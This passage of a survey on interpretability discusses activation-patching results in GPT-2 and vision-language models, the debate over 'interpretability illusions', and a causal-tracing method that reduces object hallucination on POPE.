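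Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They trained a direction to change the model's answer when patched, first in the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where 100% means the two names are tied on average.

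| Patched at the last token | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
| One MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that can't affect the component's output. An MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on them. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine.

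#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions real facts about how the network represents information, and argue that a genuine direction can also fail the test. In the tiny network, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction and patch along what remains. The output rises only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5, even though this unit does the copying.

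That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect it. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles.

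The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues reproduced the MLP result but think that finding a direction that changes only about 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They also point out that halving a preference can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log-odds halve but the model behaves almost exactly as before. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that many components may contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

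Their results are a reason for caution about the MLP direction, whichever word one prefers. Patching the whole MLP state has no useful effect, and most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that can't affect the output by itself. Reporting only the 46.7% would give a misleading picture of what this MLP normally does.

### Other images and questions

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kinds of input tested. Even a change of question set can alter them, as it did for Gemma's repair limit. Results may also differ between real photographs and artificially damaged ones.

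Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image tokens from real low-light photographs with those from a grey image. Answers stopped depending on the image tokens 2.25–2.57 layers earlier, on average, than they did with the clean photographs used to predict repair limits. They don't attribute the difference to darkness alone, because the task also changed. The difference is still larger than those they found between blur, noise and artificial low light, so a limit measured with synthetic damage may not apply to photographs taken at night.

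### From finding a site to fixing errors

Researchers often check a localisation result by changing the model at the site they have found. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain that a successful change doesn't show that the site was necessary, that it was the best place to intervene, or that sites with higher localisation scores are easier to edit. They found that researchers could change a fact in a text model by editing weights that did not appear to store it.

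Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of its weights. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a route the model doesn't normally use, even in a layer that wasn't involved in recalling the old one.

Patching results may still help researchers choose which components to change. Strengthening attention heads selected by patching raised accuracy on spatial questions, and *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* reports a similar attempt to reduce hallucinations. In that paper, Li, Ye and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects present in noisy photographs, restored one component at a time, and measured how far the probability of "yes" recovered. Attention outputs in the middle layers had especially strong effects at the last token.

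They then amplified these outputs in ordinary runs, without a clean donor. For attention, the new output at a later layer ℓ is

$$\tilde{a}_\ell = a_\ell + \lambda \sum_{k < \ell} R_k\, a_k$$

where *a*<sub>k</sub> is the output of a selected earlier layer, *R*<sub>k</sub> is its restoration score and λ sets the overall strength. The method uses the three highest-scoring source layers and up to ten target layers, does the same for MLP outputs, and rescales each result to its original length. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on POPE's hardest questions.

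| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.96% |
| Full method | 85.17% |
| Without restoration scores as weights | 84.42% |
| Limited to the first ten layers | 78.46% |
| Limited to the last ten layers | 80.42% |

The results suggest that the method did not simply make the model say "yes" more often, which was a possibility because "yes" was the right answer to every tracing question. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that wrong "yes" answers fell from about 15% to 9% of absent objects, while correct ones rose from about 73% to 79% of present objects.

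The layer comparison supports the choice of middle layers, though confining the method to ten layers also leaves fewer source-target pairs. A comparison with randomly chosen middle layers would be more convincing. The restoration scores add little as weights, since the method keeps 5.5 of its 6.2 points of improvement without them. The scores may therefore help find a promising range of layers without showing how strongly to change each one.

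The benefit also varies between models and tests. Li and colleagues raised the POPE score of Qwen2-VL-7B by only 0.6 points and that of InternVL2-8B by 1.0. But in longer image descriptions, one measure of invented objects fell from 24.8 to 14.2 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.2 to 30.7 for InternVL2-8B.
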